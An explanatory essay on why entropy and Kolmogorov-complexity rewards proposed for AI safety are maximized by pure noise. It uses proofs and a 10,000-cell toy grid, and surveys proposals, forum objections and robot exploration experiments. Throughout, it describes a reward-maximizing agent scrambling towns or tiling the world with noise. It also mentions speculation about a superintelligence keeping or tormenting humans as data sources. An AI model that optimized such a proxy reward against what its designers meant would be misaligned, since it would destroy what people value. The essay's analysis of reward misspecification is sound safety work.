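# Why entropy and algorithmic-complexity rewards are maximized by pure noise

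## The proposal to reward an AI for complexity in its surroundings

A complexity reward is all or part of an artificial agent's reward, and it rises with some formal measure of the complexity of the agent's environment. Several writers have proposed such rewards, or relied on a similar idea, hoping that a powerful AI would then value living things, cities and cultures and leave them intact. But the standard formal measures are all highest for noise, meaning data whose symbols are independent and equally likely, like the record of fair coin flips. These measures are Shannon entropy (the average number of bits needed to report an outcome from a given probability distribution), Kolmogorov complexity (the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string and stops) and the size of a compressed file. Given a few further premises about what the agent can do and foresee, it would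 earn the most reward by scrambling its surroundings.

Rewarding an AI for complexity is appealing because complexity looks like a single quantity, measurable from outside, that falls when someone destroys the things people care about. A rainforest, a research library and an old city have little in common except that each holds a great deal of intricate detail and most people would be sorry to lose it. A burnt field or a parking lot has less detail, and people mind less about it. The alternative is to list the things people care about one by one, which would take a much longer specification than "keep the world complex" and is hard to do. LessWrong's *complexity of value*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, explains that the things people want for their own sake have many elements that do not reduce to one another, and that leaving one out can spoil the rest. For example,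 a future that kept every human value except novelty might consist of individuals who replay one optimal experience forever.

A long list of values need not include complexity. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (Wei Dai, 2010) points out that complicated values can lead to a simple future. If the separate values are added together, and only a few of them keep growing as resources grow, those few end up shaping nearly everything.

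### Agents, rewards and bits

Most of the AI proposals borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. An agent is a program that observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program so that its actions bring in more reward over time. The designer chooses the rule that turns situations into rewards, but training uses only the resulting numbers, not what the designer meant by them.

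To reward complexity, the designer has to turn the state of the world into data. Anything a sensor can record can be written as a string of bits (0s and 1s). For example, a program can read a camera image row by row and write a fixed number of bits for each pixel's color. A complexity measure $C$ then assigns a number to the string. Lossless compression rewrites a string as a shorter one from which a fixed procedure can recover the original exactly. This works only if the string has structure, meaning regularity that allows a description shorter than the string itself.

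Even with $C$ settled, "reward complexity" is ambiguous. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$.

- A reward for the level pays $C(s_t)$ at every step.
- A reward for the increase pays $C(s_t) - C(s_{t-1})$. Over a whole run these payments add up to the final level minus the starting level, so for an agent that does not discount the future only the end state matters.
- A reward for avoiding loss pays nothing for gains and charges the agent whenever the world stands below its starting level: $-\max(0,\, C(s_0) - C(s_t))$.

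Suppose a town scores 3,000, bare ground scores close to 0, and the agent acts for ten steps. If it leaves the town alone, it receives 30,000 under the level reward and nothing under the other two rules. If it bulldozes the town at the first step, it forgoes about 30,000 under the level reward, loses about 3,000 once under the increase reward, and loses about 3,000 at each of the ten steps under the loss rule. All three rules therefore discourage bulldozing the town, but they protect it only because of its score. If the agent replaces the town with something that scores 4,000, it receives no penalty under any of the rules, and under the level and increase rewards it receives more than if it had left the town alone.

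### Who has proposed it

The most explicit proposal for AI appears in *How to Pick Strawberries Safely* (2022), by Buckley, O'Hare and Collier of University College Dublin. In a long game, the only natural reward may come at the very end, so an agent learns slowly. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice known as reward shaping, but these have a history of producing absurd behavior. Buckley and colleagues proposed computing an intermediate reward from the image of the environment, which they call objective because it is meant to be free of designers' personal choices.

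Their other motive is safety. The title alludes to a thought experiment by Elon Musk in which an AI whose only goal is to produce strawberries levels cities to make room for farmland. Buckley and colleagues conclude that a reward chosen by self-interested creators gives an agent no reason to respect anything else. They hope a reward for complexity would motivate "only further complexification" of the surroundings and avoid losses to the economy and to ecosystems. They take the idea of complexity from biology, citing the evolutionary biologist Daniel McShea on the tendency of living systems to grow more complex over time. They also tried the agent in a base-building strategy game.

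The proposed formula does not quite match the hope behind it. It takes the complexity of the current image, subtracts the lowest value met so far, and divides by the difference between the highest possible value and that lowest one. The reward therefore tracks the current level of complexity. It falls when complexity falls, but it stays the same if a city is replaced by something else with the same score, and it rises if the replacement scores higher.

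Buckley and colleagues concede that Kolmogorov complexity would rank an image of a living system below random static, because the regularities of living things make the image compressible, and they call such results absurd. They use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image through a narrow internal layer and then tries to reconstruct it. The narrow layer cannot hold enough detail to reconstruct static well, and the team takes this as assurance that static will not score high. But their equation adds up only the entropies of the network's internal feature maps. It has no term for reconstruction quality, so poor reconstruction does not guarantee that static will score low.

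Musk himself offered a looser version of the idea on July 14, 2023, in a live audio talk about his new company xAI. As Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (2023), he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than we are. Musk did not say how to measure interest, so his claim does not define a complexity reward. Much of the AI's behavior would depend on how an engineer turned "curious" into a number. One common method rewards an agent when its observations differ from its predictions.

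*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* (Macro Flaneur, 2023), an essay from the same year, reaches a similar conclusion without any reward for complexity. It predicts what a superintelligence would want whatever its final goal. The essay treats learning as compression: an agent that finds the patterns in its data has a shorter and more accurate picture of the world, and accurate beliefs help with any goal. The agent therefore keeps needing new data, which its own simulations can't supply because they only unfold patterns it already has. Most of the known universe is empty or monotonous, so life on Earth and human civilization are the richest source of new patterns. Even an AI whose only goal is paperclips would keep humanity to study, in case some pattern found here helps it against a distant rival whose only goal is screwdrivers. It would also interfere as little as possible,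 to keep the data clean. As evidence, the essay says that people protect complexity in this way as they grow more powerful, for example by shielding the Nicobar islanders from contact and sterilizing Mars probes.

A commenter under the essay asked how likely it is that a flourishing society of happy humans is the best source of novelty a superhuman mind could devise. The commenter suggested that such a mind might prefer humans at forced labor, engineered organisms, or "some carefully designed chaotic mechanism". The reply was that interference contaminates the data, much as training one language model on the output of another does. That gives an AI some reason not to interfere with a source it is studying, but less clearly a reason to prefer humans to a new source built from scratch. Macro Flaneur specifies compressible complexity, which rules out pure static because there is nothing in it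 to learn, but the essay gives no way to measure how much of the right kind of complexity a thing contains. An AI could also keep people without treating them well. Shin recalls a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer has killed everyone but five people, whom it tortures for entertainment.

Related ideas appear outside AI safety. In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal treat organized complexity as an intrinsic value for ethics in general. In computational creativity, Brown and Ventura (2022) combine two earlier suggestions. The first is that an AI's choices of action are creative works that an aesthetic filter could screen for ethics. The second is that measures related to Kolmogorov complexity can indicate novelty and value.

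### Early objections

The objection about noise is older than any of these proposals. By 2007, enthusiasm for complexity as the one goal to give an AI was already familiar enough that *Fake Utility Functions* (Yudkowsky, 2007) used it as an example of people who fall for a simple "supergoal" and stop looking for problems with it.

A short exchange on LessWrong two years later contains most of the later debate. It took place in the comments on *My main problem with utilitarianism*, in which taw (2009) argued that giving people what they want barely makes them happier. A commenter, PhilGoetz, wrote that "our social utility function", the quantity a society should try to maximize, ought to include a term for the complexity of the universe, society, the environment and our minds. He thought that, with some interpretation, this term might even be enough by itself. Another user, steven0461, answered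 that he valued particular things that happen to be complex, and that complexity which hits no target is just randomness. Scott Alexander, a blogger who also published a reply to Musk's plan in 2023, wrote that any formal definition of complexity would lead to "tiling the universe" with random noise, fractals or some other uninteresting system with a great many variables. He suspected that people's love of complexity is a by-product of their many other desires and would disappear once those were satisfied.

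Alexander invited PhilGoetz to persuade him with a more rigorous definition, and the user Bongo asked the advocates whether they accepted the noise or had a way around it. None of the answers supplied a definition. One sympathizer, timtyler, replied that living systems do produce complex, high-entropy states, and asked what was wrong with that.

Alexander gave no proof, and the mathematics of the standard measures can't support a claim as broad as "any formal way." His two main examples, fractals and noise, also differ in Kolmogorov complexity. A fractal looks endlessly detailed, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a few lines of code can draw it, while noise has no such short program. The measure used to reward an agent would determine which of the two it produces.

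A few years later, another LessWrong user defended the intuition without proposing anything for AI. In *complexity based moral values*, Dmytry (2012) suggested that people judge by a vague notion of complexity when they admire happiness that comes from rich experience and recoil from happiness produced by a wire and a battery. Dmytry acknowledged that truly random values have high Kolmogorov complexity, whereas people intuitively consider both static and very regular signals low in complexity. When the commenter lukstafi remarked that pursuing complexity at face value would mean pursuing entropy, Dmytry agreed and said that the way to maximize it in a person would be to heat them to the highest attainable temperature or throw them into a black hole.

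A useful reply under that post compares complexity in morality with consistency in belief. True beliefs are consistent with each other, but making your beliefs consistent may not make them true, because you may change a true belief to fit a false one. Similarly, the things people value tend to be complex, but making things more complex won't necessarily produce more of what people value. The case for a complexity reward relies on a correlation between complexity and value that holds across existing forests and cities, but a strong optimizer could produce things unlike them, for which the correlation may not hold.

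### A world of 10,000 cells

A toy world lets us check each measure against the intuition. The world is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each black or white. Reading the grid row by row, with 1 for black and 0 for white, turns every state of the world into a string of 10,000 bits. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ such states, but five are enough for this check.

| State | Black cells | A way to write it down exactly |
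|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | "All white" |
| Checkerboard | 5,000 | "Black where row number plus column number is odd" |
| Town plan | 3,000 | A compressed file of 3,000 bits |
| Pseudorandom pattern | about 5,000 | A 128-bit seed and a short generator program |
| Coin flips | about 5,000 | Almost certainly nothing much shorter than the 10,000 bits themselves |

The town plan shows walls in black and streets, yards and a square in white. Its compressed size is assumed, but the assumption is reasonable because streets run straight and houses have similar shapes, so a cell's neighbors are a good guide to its color. It is a coincidence that the plan has 3,000 black cells and also compresses to 3,000 bits. A short deterministic program generates the pseudorandom pattern by stretching the seed into 10,000 bits that practical tests cannot tell from noise. For the last state, someone flips a fair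 coin for each cell and colors it black on heads. The coins could produce the town plan, with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, but "coin flips" here means a typical result, which looks like gray static.

Ribbonfarm's *Tendrils of Mess in our Brains* (2017) uses nearly the same picture to explain entropy. A field of pure black or pure white takes hardly any bits to describe, and nobody can compress a field of random pixels. The essay adds that neither is what people call a mess, because a mess needs some visible hint of the order it departs from. The coin-flip grid likewise does not look like a town in disarray, because nothing in it suggests a town.

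The motive for the proposal, not mathematics, determines which of the five grids a complexity reward should prefer. Someone who wants an AI to keep forests, libraries and cities would want the town plan to score highest, and in particular higher than the coin flips. They would also want the pseudorandom pattern to score about as low as the coin flips, since both look like the same gray static. How the blank grid compares with the checkerboard hardly matters.

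## Shannon entropy and why equal probabilities maximize it

Shannon entropy, the oldest of the three standard measures, comes from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) asked how much capacity a channel needs to carry the messages from a given source. The equipment has to work for any message someone might send, so he considered every possible message and its probability. He set their meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The mathematician Warren Weaver, who later wrote an introduction to the theory, warned that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information in this sense (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*).

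Suppose a source produces one of $n$ outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Its entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where an outcome of probability 0 adds nothing. The quantity $-\log_2 p_i$ is the ideal length of a codeword for outcome $i$, so $H$ is the average cost of reporting an outcome with the best possible code. Take four weather reports with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 cost 1.75 bits on average, which is exactly the entropy. If the four reports are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and no code beats plain two-bit labels. Shannon proved that for long messages some code comes as close as anyone likes to $H$ bits per symbol, and that no code does better.

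He also showed that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three requirements. It must vary continuously with the probabilities and grow with $n$ when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely, and the entropy of a choice made in two steps must equal the weighted sum of the entropies of the steps. But he gave this result little weight, and wrote that the real justification of the definition would lie in its implications. Those implications concern the resources needed for communication, so using entropy to judge a landscape needs a separate argument.

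Shannon generated samples of artificial English using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. When he made all 27 symbols equally likely and independent, the text began "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When he instead drew whole words, matching how often one word follows another in real prose, he got phrases like "attack on an English writer". The first source has the higher entropy, $\log_2 27$ or about 4.75 bits per symbol. Shannon estimated that ordinary English has roughly half of that, counting regularities up to about eight letters long. A reward for entropy per symbol would therefore be higher for pages of random letters than for books.

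Rewarding low entropy instead doesn't help, because in the world of 10,000 cells it would favor the blank grid. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) criticize defining structure as "one minus disorder". They treat pattern and randomness as separate properties, so a low value of one does not imply a high value of the other.

### Proof of the maximum

Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $n$ outcomes probability $1/n$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to a distribution $q$ is

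$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is the average number of extra bits someone pays for using a code designed for $q$ when the outcomes really follow $p$. With $q = u$ it becomes

$$D(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 (n\,p_i) = \log_2 n - H(p).$$

So the entropy falls short of $\log_2 n$ by exactly this divergence, and it remains to show that the divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm satisfies $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Putting $x = u_i/p_i$ for every outcome that has positive probability gives

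$$-D(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_{p_i>0} p_i \log_2 \frac{u_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{p_i>0} p_i\left(\frac{u_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\sum_{p_i>0} u_i - 1\right) \le 0.$$

Hence $H(p) \le \log_2 n$. Equality requires $p_i = 1/n$ for every outcome with positive probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, all $n$ outcomes must then have probability $1/n$. For example, a cell that is black with probability 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Its divergence from a fair coin is 0.12 bits, the difference between its entropy and the 1-bit maximum.

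Shannon stated this maximum without a proof, but he added that any change that brings two unequal probabilities closer together raises $H$. An agent that improves its score in small steps therefore can't get stuck at a lower peak on the way to the uniform distribution.

The proof requires only that the $u_i$ add up to 1, not that they are equal, so $D(p\,\|\,q) \ge 0$ for every distribution $q$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the colors of two cells. The difference $H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$ is the divergence from their joint distribution to the distribution they would have if they were independent. Since this divergence can't be negative, the joint entropy is at most the sum of the separate entropies, and it equals the sum only if the cells are independent. For example, two cells that are each black half the time have a joint entropy of 1 bit if they always match and 2 bits if they are independent.

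For the whole grid,

$$H(X_1, \dots, X_{10{,}000}) \;\le\; \sum_i H(X_i) \;\le\; 10{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

The first inequality is an equality only if the cells are independent, and the second only if each cell is black with probability 1/2. A source that meets both conditions is noise, so no other source reaches 10,000 bits.

Limits on what the agent can do lower the maximum entropy, but a uniform distribution over the possible arrangements still achieves it. Suppose the agent can move the town's 3,000 black cells but can't add or remove any. The same proof applies, with $n$ now the number of ways to place 3,000 black cells on the grid. The agent would maximize entropy, at about 8,806 bits, by scattering the cells at random so that all these arrangements are equally likely.

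### Probabilities over whole states

The proof is about probability distributions, so a single grid like the town plan has no entropy until someone specifies which other grids could have occurred and how likely each one was. "The entropy of the environment" can therefore mean several things, depending on whose probabilities go into the formula.

The most literal choice of distribution gives a probability to each of the $2^{10{,}000}$ possible grids. The agent then reaches the maximum entropy of 10,000 bits by flipping a fair coin for each cell's color. But this score measures the agent's procedure, not the grid it produces. If the agent follows a fixed plan and nothing else in the world is random, the entropy is 0 bits, whether the agent builds a city or leaves the ground bare. If it flips coins, it scores 10,000 bits even in the extremely unlikely case that they produce the town plan.

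An agent could combine the two by picking a town at random, but it would then lose most of the reward. There are only $2^{3{,}000}$ different files of 3,000 bits, so if every town compresses to a file of that length, a random choice among towns has at most 3,000 bits of entropy.

The probabilities could also be an observer's beliefs about the grid. Entropy is then an odd measure of how much there is to see, because the agent can raise it by keeping the observer ignorant, and it drops to zero as soon as the observer sees every cell.

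### How often an agent visits each state

Robotics researchers use a different distribution, the share of time an agent spends in each state. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed maximizing the entropy of this distribution so that an agent can explore before it is given a task. The ideal is to spend equal time in every state, as far as the environment allows. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) describes a version that gives a reward at each step. The agent fits a model to the states it has visited, and the reward for each new state is minus the logarithm of its estimated probability, so rarely visited states get the largest rewards. More recently, the tutorial *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) recommends that physical exploration maximize the entropy of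 an agent's path through its states rather than the entropy of its actions.

This objective rewards change. An agent that scrambles the grid once and then stops scores zero in the long run, because it spends all its time in one state. In a single run of a million steps, the visit frequencies can have at most $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits, of entropy. The agent gets all 20 if it never repeats a grid, whether it works through a million town plans or a million screens of static. The difference between town plans and static shows only over a far longer time. Almost all of the $2^{10{,}000}$ grids look like static, so an agent that divided its time equally among them would hardly ever show a town. The agent could achieve this equal division by flipping a coin for every cell at each step. It could also do it without randomness, by treating the grid as a 10,000-digit binary counter and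 adding 1 at each step.

An agent that maximizes state entropy is also not especially attracted to a source of noise in one place. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) built a small maze with one location, a "noisy TV", where they could make what happened next more random. The agent that maximized state entropy ended up visiting all locations equally, while agents using the other exploration methods they tested spent too much time at the noisy one.

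Whether the agent disturbs things depends on what counts as its state. In the largest test by Hazan and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant had a state made up of its own position, posture and motion. It had nothing to disturb, and it learned to cover more ground. Now add a movable block to the state. Shannon's rule for joint entropy is

$$H(\text{body}, \text{block}) = H(\text{body}) + H(\text{block} \mid \text{body}),$$

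where the last term is the uncertainty about the block that remains once the robot's own position is known. If the robot and the block each have 10,000 possible positions, moving about earns at most 13.3 bits. Moving the block as well can earn another 13.3, and every further object adds a term of its own. So the agent has a reason to disturb objects when the measured state includes them and it is able to move them.

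Experiments support this. Lee and colleagues also trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a knob so that it spent equal time at every angle. On the real hardware, the hand turned the knob more often and further in both directions than it did under a standard method that randomizes actions. For a simulated arm and a block on a table, they used entropy but also gave a low target probability to states where the block had fallen off. *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021) describes a robot that earns reward for putting objects into arrangements unlike the recent ones. It also earns reward for getting close to the objects, since it has to reach them before it can move them.

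Including the objects in the state may not be enough, because a learning agent takes whatever variety is easiest to find. In *FOCUS*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) compared two simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. One maximized the entropy of its internal representation of the whole scene, and the other maximized the entropy of separate representations of each object. The object-based arm moved a banana 0.38 meters per episode and a can 0.49 meters, while the whole-scene arm moved them 0.04 and 0.14 meters. The gap was much smaller on a faucet. One known reason for such gaps is that an arm can change the whole picture just by changing its pose near the camera. In a later paper, also titled *FOCUS*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to ten tasks and found that the whole-scene agent interacted with objects only slightly more than one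 that acted at random.

A similar problem arises when the agent measures the entropy of its observations instead of the true state of the world. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) points out that the agent can then raise the entropy by pointing its camera in every direction, which would not damage the town.

The measured state can also include another creature. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) simulates an agent that controls a fence confining its pet, and the agent's state includes the pet's location. When the reward counted only the entropy of the agent's own actions, the agent kept the fence open about half the time. When state entropy counted equally, it kept the fence open nearly all the time, because a roaming pet produces more varied states. The paper calls this more "altruistic", in quotation marks. This is the best case for rewarding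 state entropy, but the agent frees the pet for the same reason that another agent pushes blocks around, which is to make its states more varied, so it would have no reason to let the pet rest.

### Frequencies inside a single state

A reward computed from one camera image needs a score for that image alone. The usual method is to count how often each symbol occurs and use those frequencies as the probabilities in the entropy formula. Shannon made the same substitution for sources he called ergodic, in which practically every long sequence has the same statistics. A town does not fit this description well, since its center differs from its outskirts, but the calculation can be done on any grid.

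The blank grid gets 0 bits per cell. The town plan, with 3,000 black cells out of 10,000, gets

$$-0.3 \log_2 0.3 - 0.7 \log_2 0.7 \approx 0.88.$$

The checkerboard is exactly half black, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. Coin flips typically give 5,000 black cells, plus or minus about 50, so their entropy is within a thousandth of a bit of 1. The checkerboard therefore roughly ties with noise, usually scoring very slightly higher, and both score above the town.

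These frequencies don't depend on where the cells are. If the agent knocks down the town and scatters the 3,000 black cells at random, the score is still 0.88, so a reward based on these frequencies would neither encourage nor penalize the change.

Counting small blocks instead of single cells takes account of arrangement. A 2-by-2 block has 16 possible patterns, so the maximum entropy is 4 bits. The grid contains 99 × 99 = 9,801 overlapping blocks. The checkerboard has only two of the 16 patterns, in almost equal numbers, so it scores 1 bit. A grid of coin flips contains all 16 about equally often and scores nearly 4 bits. The town can't exceed about 3.5 bits, four times its score per cell, and would score well below that because neighboring cells in a wall or a yard usually match. Scattering its black cells at random would remove those matches and raise the score to about 3.5 bits. Block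 entropy therefore distinguishes the checkerboard from noise, but it still rewards the agent for scrambling the town.

Even maximum block entropy doesn't show that a grid is random. A de Bruijn sequence contains every possible run of $k$ bits exactly once. For $k = 3$, one example is 0001110100, where sliding a three-bit window along the sequence shows each of the eight patterns once. The patterns are equally frequent, so their entropy is the maximum of 3 bits. Yet a few lines of code can generate such a sequence. The code starts with $k$ zeros and repeatedly adds a 1, or a 0 if the 1 would repeat an earlier run, and stops when either bit would repeat one. With $k = 13$, this produces 8,204 bits in which every 13-bit run is equally frequent, enough to fill most of the grid row by row.

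The same method works in two dimensions. If a grid is covered with copies of a 4-by-4 tile whose rows are 1011, 1000, 0001 and 1101, each of the 16 possible 2-by-2 patterns appears once per tile, counting patterns that cross tile boundaries, apart from a small deficit at the edges of the grid. This repeating grid scores 3.9996 bits. Grids of coin flips average about 3.9989 bits, because chance leaves their pattern frequencies slightly uneven.

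| State | Cells (at most 1 bit) | 2-by-2 blocks (at most 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | 1 | 1 |
| Town plan | 0.88 | below about 3.5 |
| Wallpaper of 4-by-4 tiles | 1 | nearly 4 |
| Pseudorandom pattern | about 1 | nearly 4 |
| Coin flips | about 1 | nearly 4 |

Larger blocks would distinguish the wallpaper from coin flips. The wallpaper contains only 16 different 4-by-4 blocks, so it scores about 4 bits, while coin flips score about 13. But the grid's size limits how large the blocks can usefully be. There are 65,536 possible 4-by-4 patterns and only 9,409 positions on the grid, so even noise falls well short of the nominal maximum of 16 bits. With much larger blocks, any grid in which no block occurs twice gets the highest attainable score, whether or not it is random.

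Noise thus reaches the maximum under every version of Shannon entropy, apart from small sampling errors when the frequencies come from a single grid. When the probabilities cover whole grids, noise is the only source that reaches the maximum. Trivial patterns also reach it under cruder versions, but the town does not rank first under any version.

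## Kolmogorov complexity and why almost every string is near the maximum

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. Unlike Shannon entropy, it can score a single grid without any probabilities. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ in either direction. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, consider a source that always sends one of two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, but both messages can be arbitrarily complex. Conversely, a source that makes all strings of $n$ bits equally likely might send $n$ zeros. The best code for that source uses $n$ bits for this string, as for every other. A program that prints the string needs only an instruction to print zeros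 and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits.

A reward based on $K$ gives noise, and almost every other possible grid, a score near the maximum, but it handles repetition better than counts of small blocks do. The wallpaper of 4-by-4 tiles nearly ties with noise when entropy is computed from 2-by-2 blocks, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a program needs only the 16 bits of the tile and an instruction to repeat it.

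### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language, so the definition fixes a universal language, one in which a programmer can write an interpreter for every other language. It also requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, so that the computer can tell where a program ends.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two universal languages there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

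$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C.$$

Grünwald and Vitányi use Lisp and Java to prove that the choice of programming language changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Putting a Java interpreter written in Lisp in front of the shortest Java program that prints $x$ gives a Lisp program that prints $x$, so the Lisp complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. A Lisp interpreter written in Java gives the opposite inequality. Neither interpreter's length depends on $x$, so the same constant works for every string.

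For a large physical system the constant is negligible. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) assume an absurdly long interpreter of 12 gibibytes, about 100 billion bits. Even then, two computers would agree on the entropy of any object to within a trillionth of a joule per kelvin, which is far too little to matter for anything visible to the naked eye. For a 10,000-cell grid, however, 100 billion bits is ten million times the grid's length.

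The theorem therefore guarantees very little for short strings. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. A language could even include a one-bit command that prints one particular screen of static. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) adds that the theorem gives no reason to expect two measures to rank short strings in the same order. Its method is to run many very small programs and treat the strings they output most often as the simplest. The resulting order changed little with the number of programs.

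The town plan's compressed file has 3,000 bits, but a program that prints the town must also contain the decompressor. If the decompressor takes 8,000 bits, the total is 11,000, which is longer than writing out the 10,000-bit grid cell by cell. The calculations below assume a language with built-in commands for printing a grid of this size and for unpacking a compressed file, so these overheads are only a few dozen bits.

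### The ceiling and the count

No string can be much more complex than it is long, because a program can always quote it. The program consists of the command "print", the $n$ bits of the string, and some way of marking where the string ends. Stating the length first is a cheap way to do that, and it gives

$$K(x) \le n + 2\log_2 n + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the fixed part of the program. For 10,000 bits the middle term is about 27. If the computer already knows the length, as it does when every grid has the same size, the bound is simply $n + c$.

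A count of short programs shows that most strings come close to this ceiling. There are $2^k$ strings of exactly $k$ bits, so the number of programs shorter than $n - c$ bits is at most

$$2^0 + 2^1 + \dots + 2^{\,n-c-1} = 2^{\,n-c} - 1.$$

There are fewer than $2^{n-c}$ binary programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each prints at most one string. So of the $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$, fewer than one in $2^c$ have a program that short.

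With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 10$, fewer than one grid in 1,024 has a program shorter than 9,990 bits, so over 99.9% of grids have a Kolmogorov complexity of at least 9,990 bits. Fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. The town's complexity is at most about 3,000 bits plus overhead, and only about one grid in $2^{7{,}000}$ can be that simple. Fair coin flips make all grids equally likely, so an agent that flips a coin for every cell has a more than 99.9% chance of scoring at least 9,990.

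Grids with short programs are rare in every language, though the choice of language affects which grids they are. A language can be designed to give a short program to any particular screen of static, but it then has one fewer short program for everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi note that the same counting argument applies to every lossless code, including those in practical compressors.

### Why structure lowers the score

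Suppose an agent starts with a screen of static and clears a yard of 20 by 20 cells, leaving it white. A program can print the static outside the yard using 9,600 bits and fill in the yard from the positions of its first and last rows and columns, which take about 27 bits. Clearing the yard therefore lowers the agent's reward by roughly 370 bits, less a small overhead. Every straight street and repeated house shape lowers the reward in the same way.

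Suppose a short program can check whether a grid has some regularity, such as mirror symmetry, and only one grid in $2^m$ has it. Another program can list the grids that pass the check in order and print the one at a given position. Writing the position takes at most $n - m$ bits, so a grid with the regularity has a complexity of at most $n - m$ plus the length of the checking program and a constant. For example, a left-right symmetric grid can't have a complexity much above 5,000, because its left half determines its right half.

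Some regularities are too slight to shorten a string's description. Knowing that one particular cell is white saves 1 bit, but specifying which cell takes about 13 bits. When a string's complexity is far below its length, however, the short program that prints it describes its structure. *Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007) states that a string is compressible if and only if it contains regularities, and if and only if it is not random.

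Complexity rewards do part of what their advocates want. A varied town with irregular lanes scores higher than a row of identical boxes, so an agent that could only build towns would have a reason to build interesting ones. But the score can keep rising after the lanes are interesting enough. The agent can raise it further by bending a wall where no simple rule predicts the bend, or by breaking the wall up.

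Even rearranging the existing material pays. Scattering the town's black cells at random leaves the single-cell entropy unchanged, but it raises Kolmogorov complexity steeply. Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, bounds the complexity of a string with $k$ ones by listing all such strings:

$$K(x \mid n) \le \log_2 \binom{n}{k} + \log_2 n + c.$$

The vertical bar means that the program is given the length $n$, which doesn't count toward the program's own length. For the town's black cells, the first term is 8,806 bits, as in the earlier entropy calculation. By the same program-counting argument, fewer than one arrangement in 1,024 has a complexity more than 10 bits below that term. Rearranging the same black cells at random therefore raises the score from about 3,000 to about 8,800.

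### The link to Shannon entropy

The two measures agree on average for any source with a simple description. Let $P$ be a computable distribution over strings, meaning that some program can calculate every probability to any desired precision, and let $K(P)$ be the length of the shortest such program. Grünwald and Vitányi give the theorem

$$0 \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\,K(x) - H(P) \;\le\; K(P) + c.$$

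The left side holds because the shortest programs are a code for the strings, and no code has an average length below the entropy. For the right side, a program can describe $P$ and then give the codeword for $x$ in the best code for $P$. This takes about $K(P) - \log_2 P(x)$ bits, and the shortest program for $x$ can't be longer. Averaging over $x$ turns the second term into the entropy.

Ten thousand fair coin flips have an entropy of 10,000 bits and a distribution that takes one line to describe, so their average complexity is 10,000 bits plus a small overhead. If each of 10,000 cells is black with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the average complexity is about 8,813 bits. Landsman shows that for independent symbols, the average complexity per symbol converges to the entropy per symbol as the strings grow longer. A similar result holds for individual infinite sequences that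 are random with respect to their source.

The term $K(P)$ matters when the source is complicated. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* considers a source that always produces the same complex string. The source's entropy is 0, but the string's complexity can exceed its length. An agent that carries out a fixed, intricate building plan is such a source. It received no reward under the entropy of whole states, but a reward based on $K$ would reward it for the plan's complexity. If the program is given $P$ as input, the gap between entropy and expected complexity shrinks to a constant, a result that Ebtekar and Hutter credit to the physicist Wojciech Zurek.

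Switching from entropy to Kolmogorov complexity fixes one problem, because the score now depends on the grid itself rather than on the agent's procedure for producing it, but pure noise still scores highest on average.

### π and pseudorandom grids

Some data look like noise but score close to zero. Landsman prints about fifty digits of π from beyond the first million and remarks that nobody would recognize them. A short program can compute π, skip the first million digits and print the next ones. Specifying how many digits to skip takes about 20 bits. For the first $n$ bits of π, the complexity grows only like $\log_2 n$, because the program's only input is $n$.

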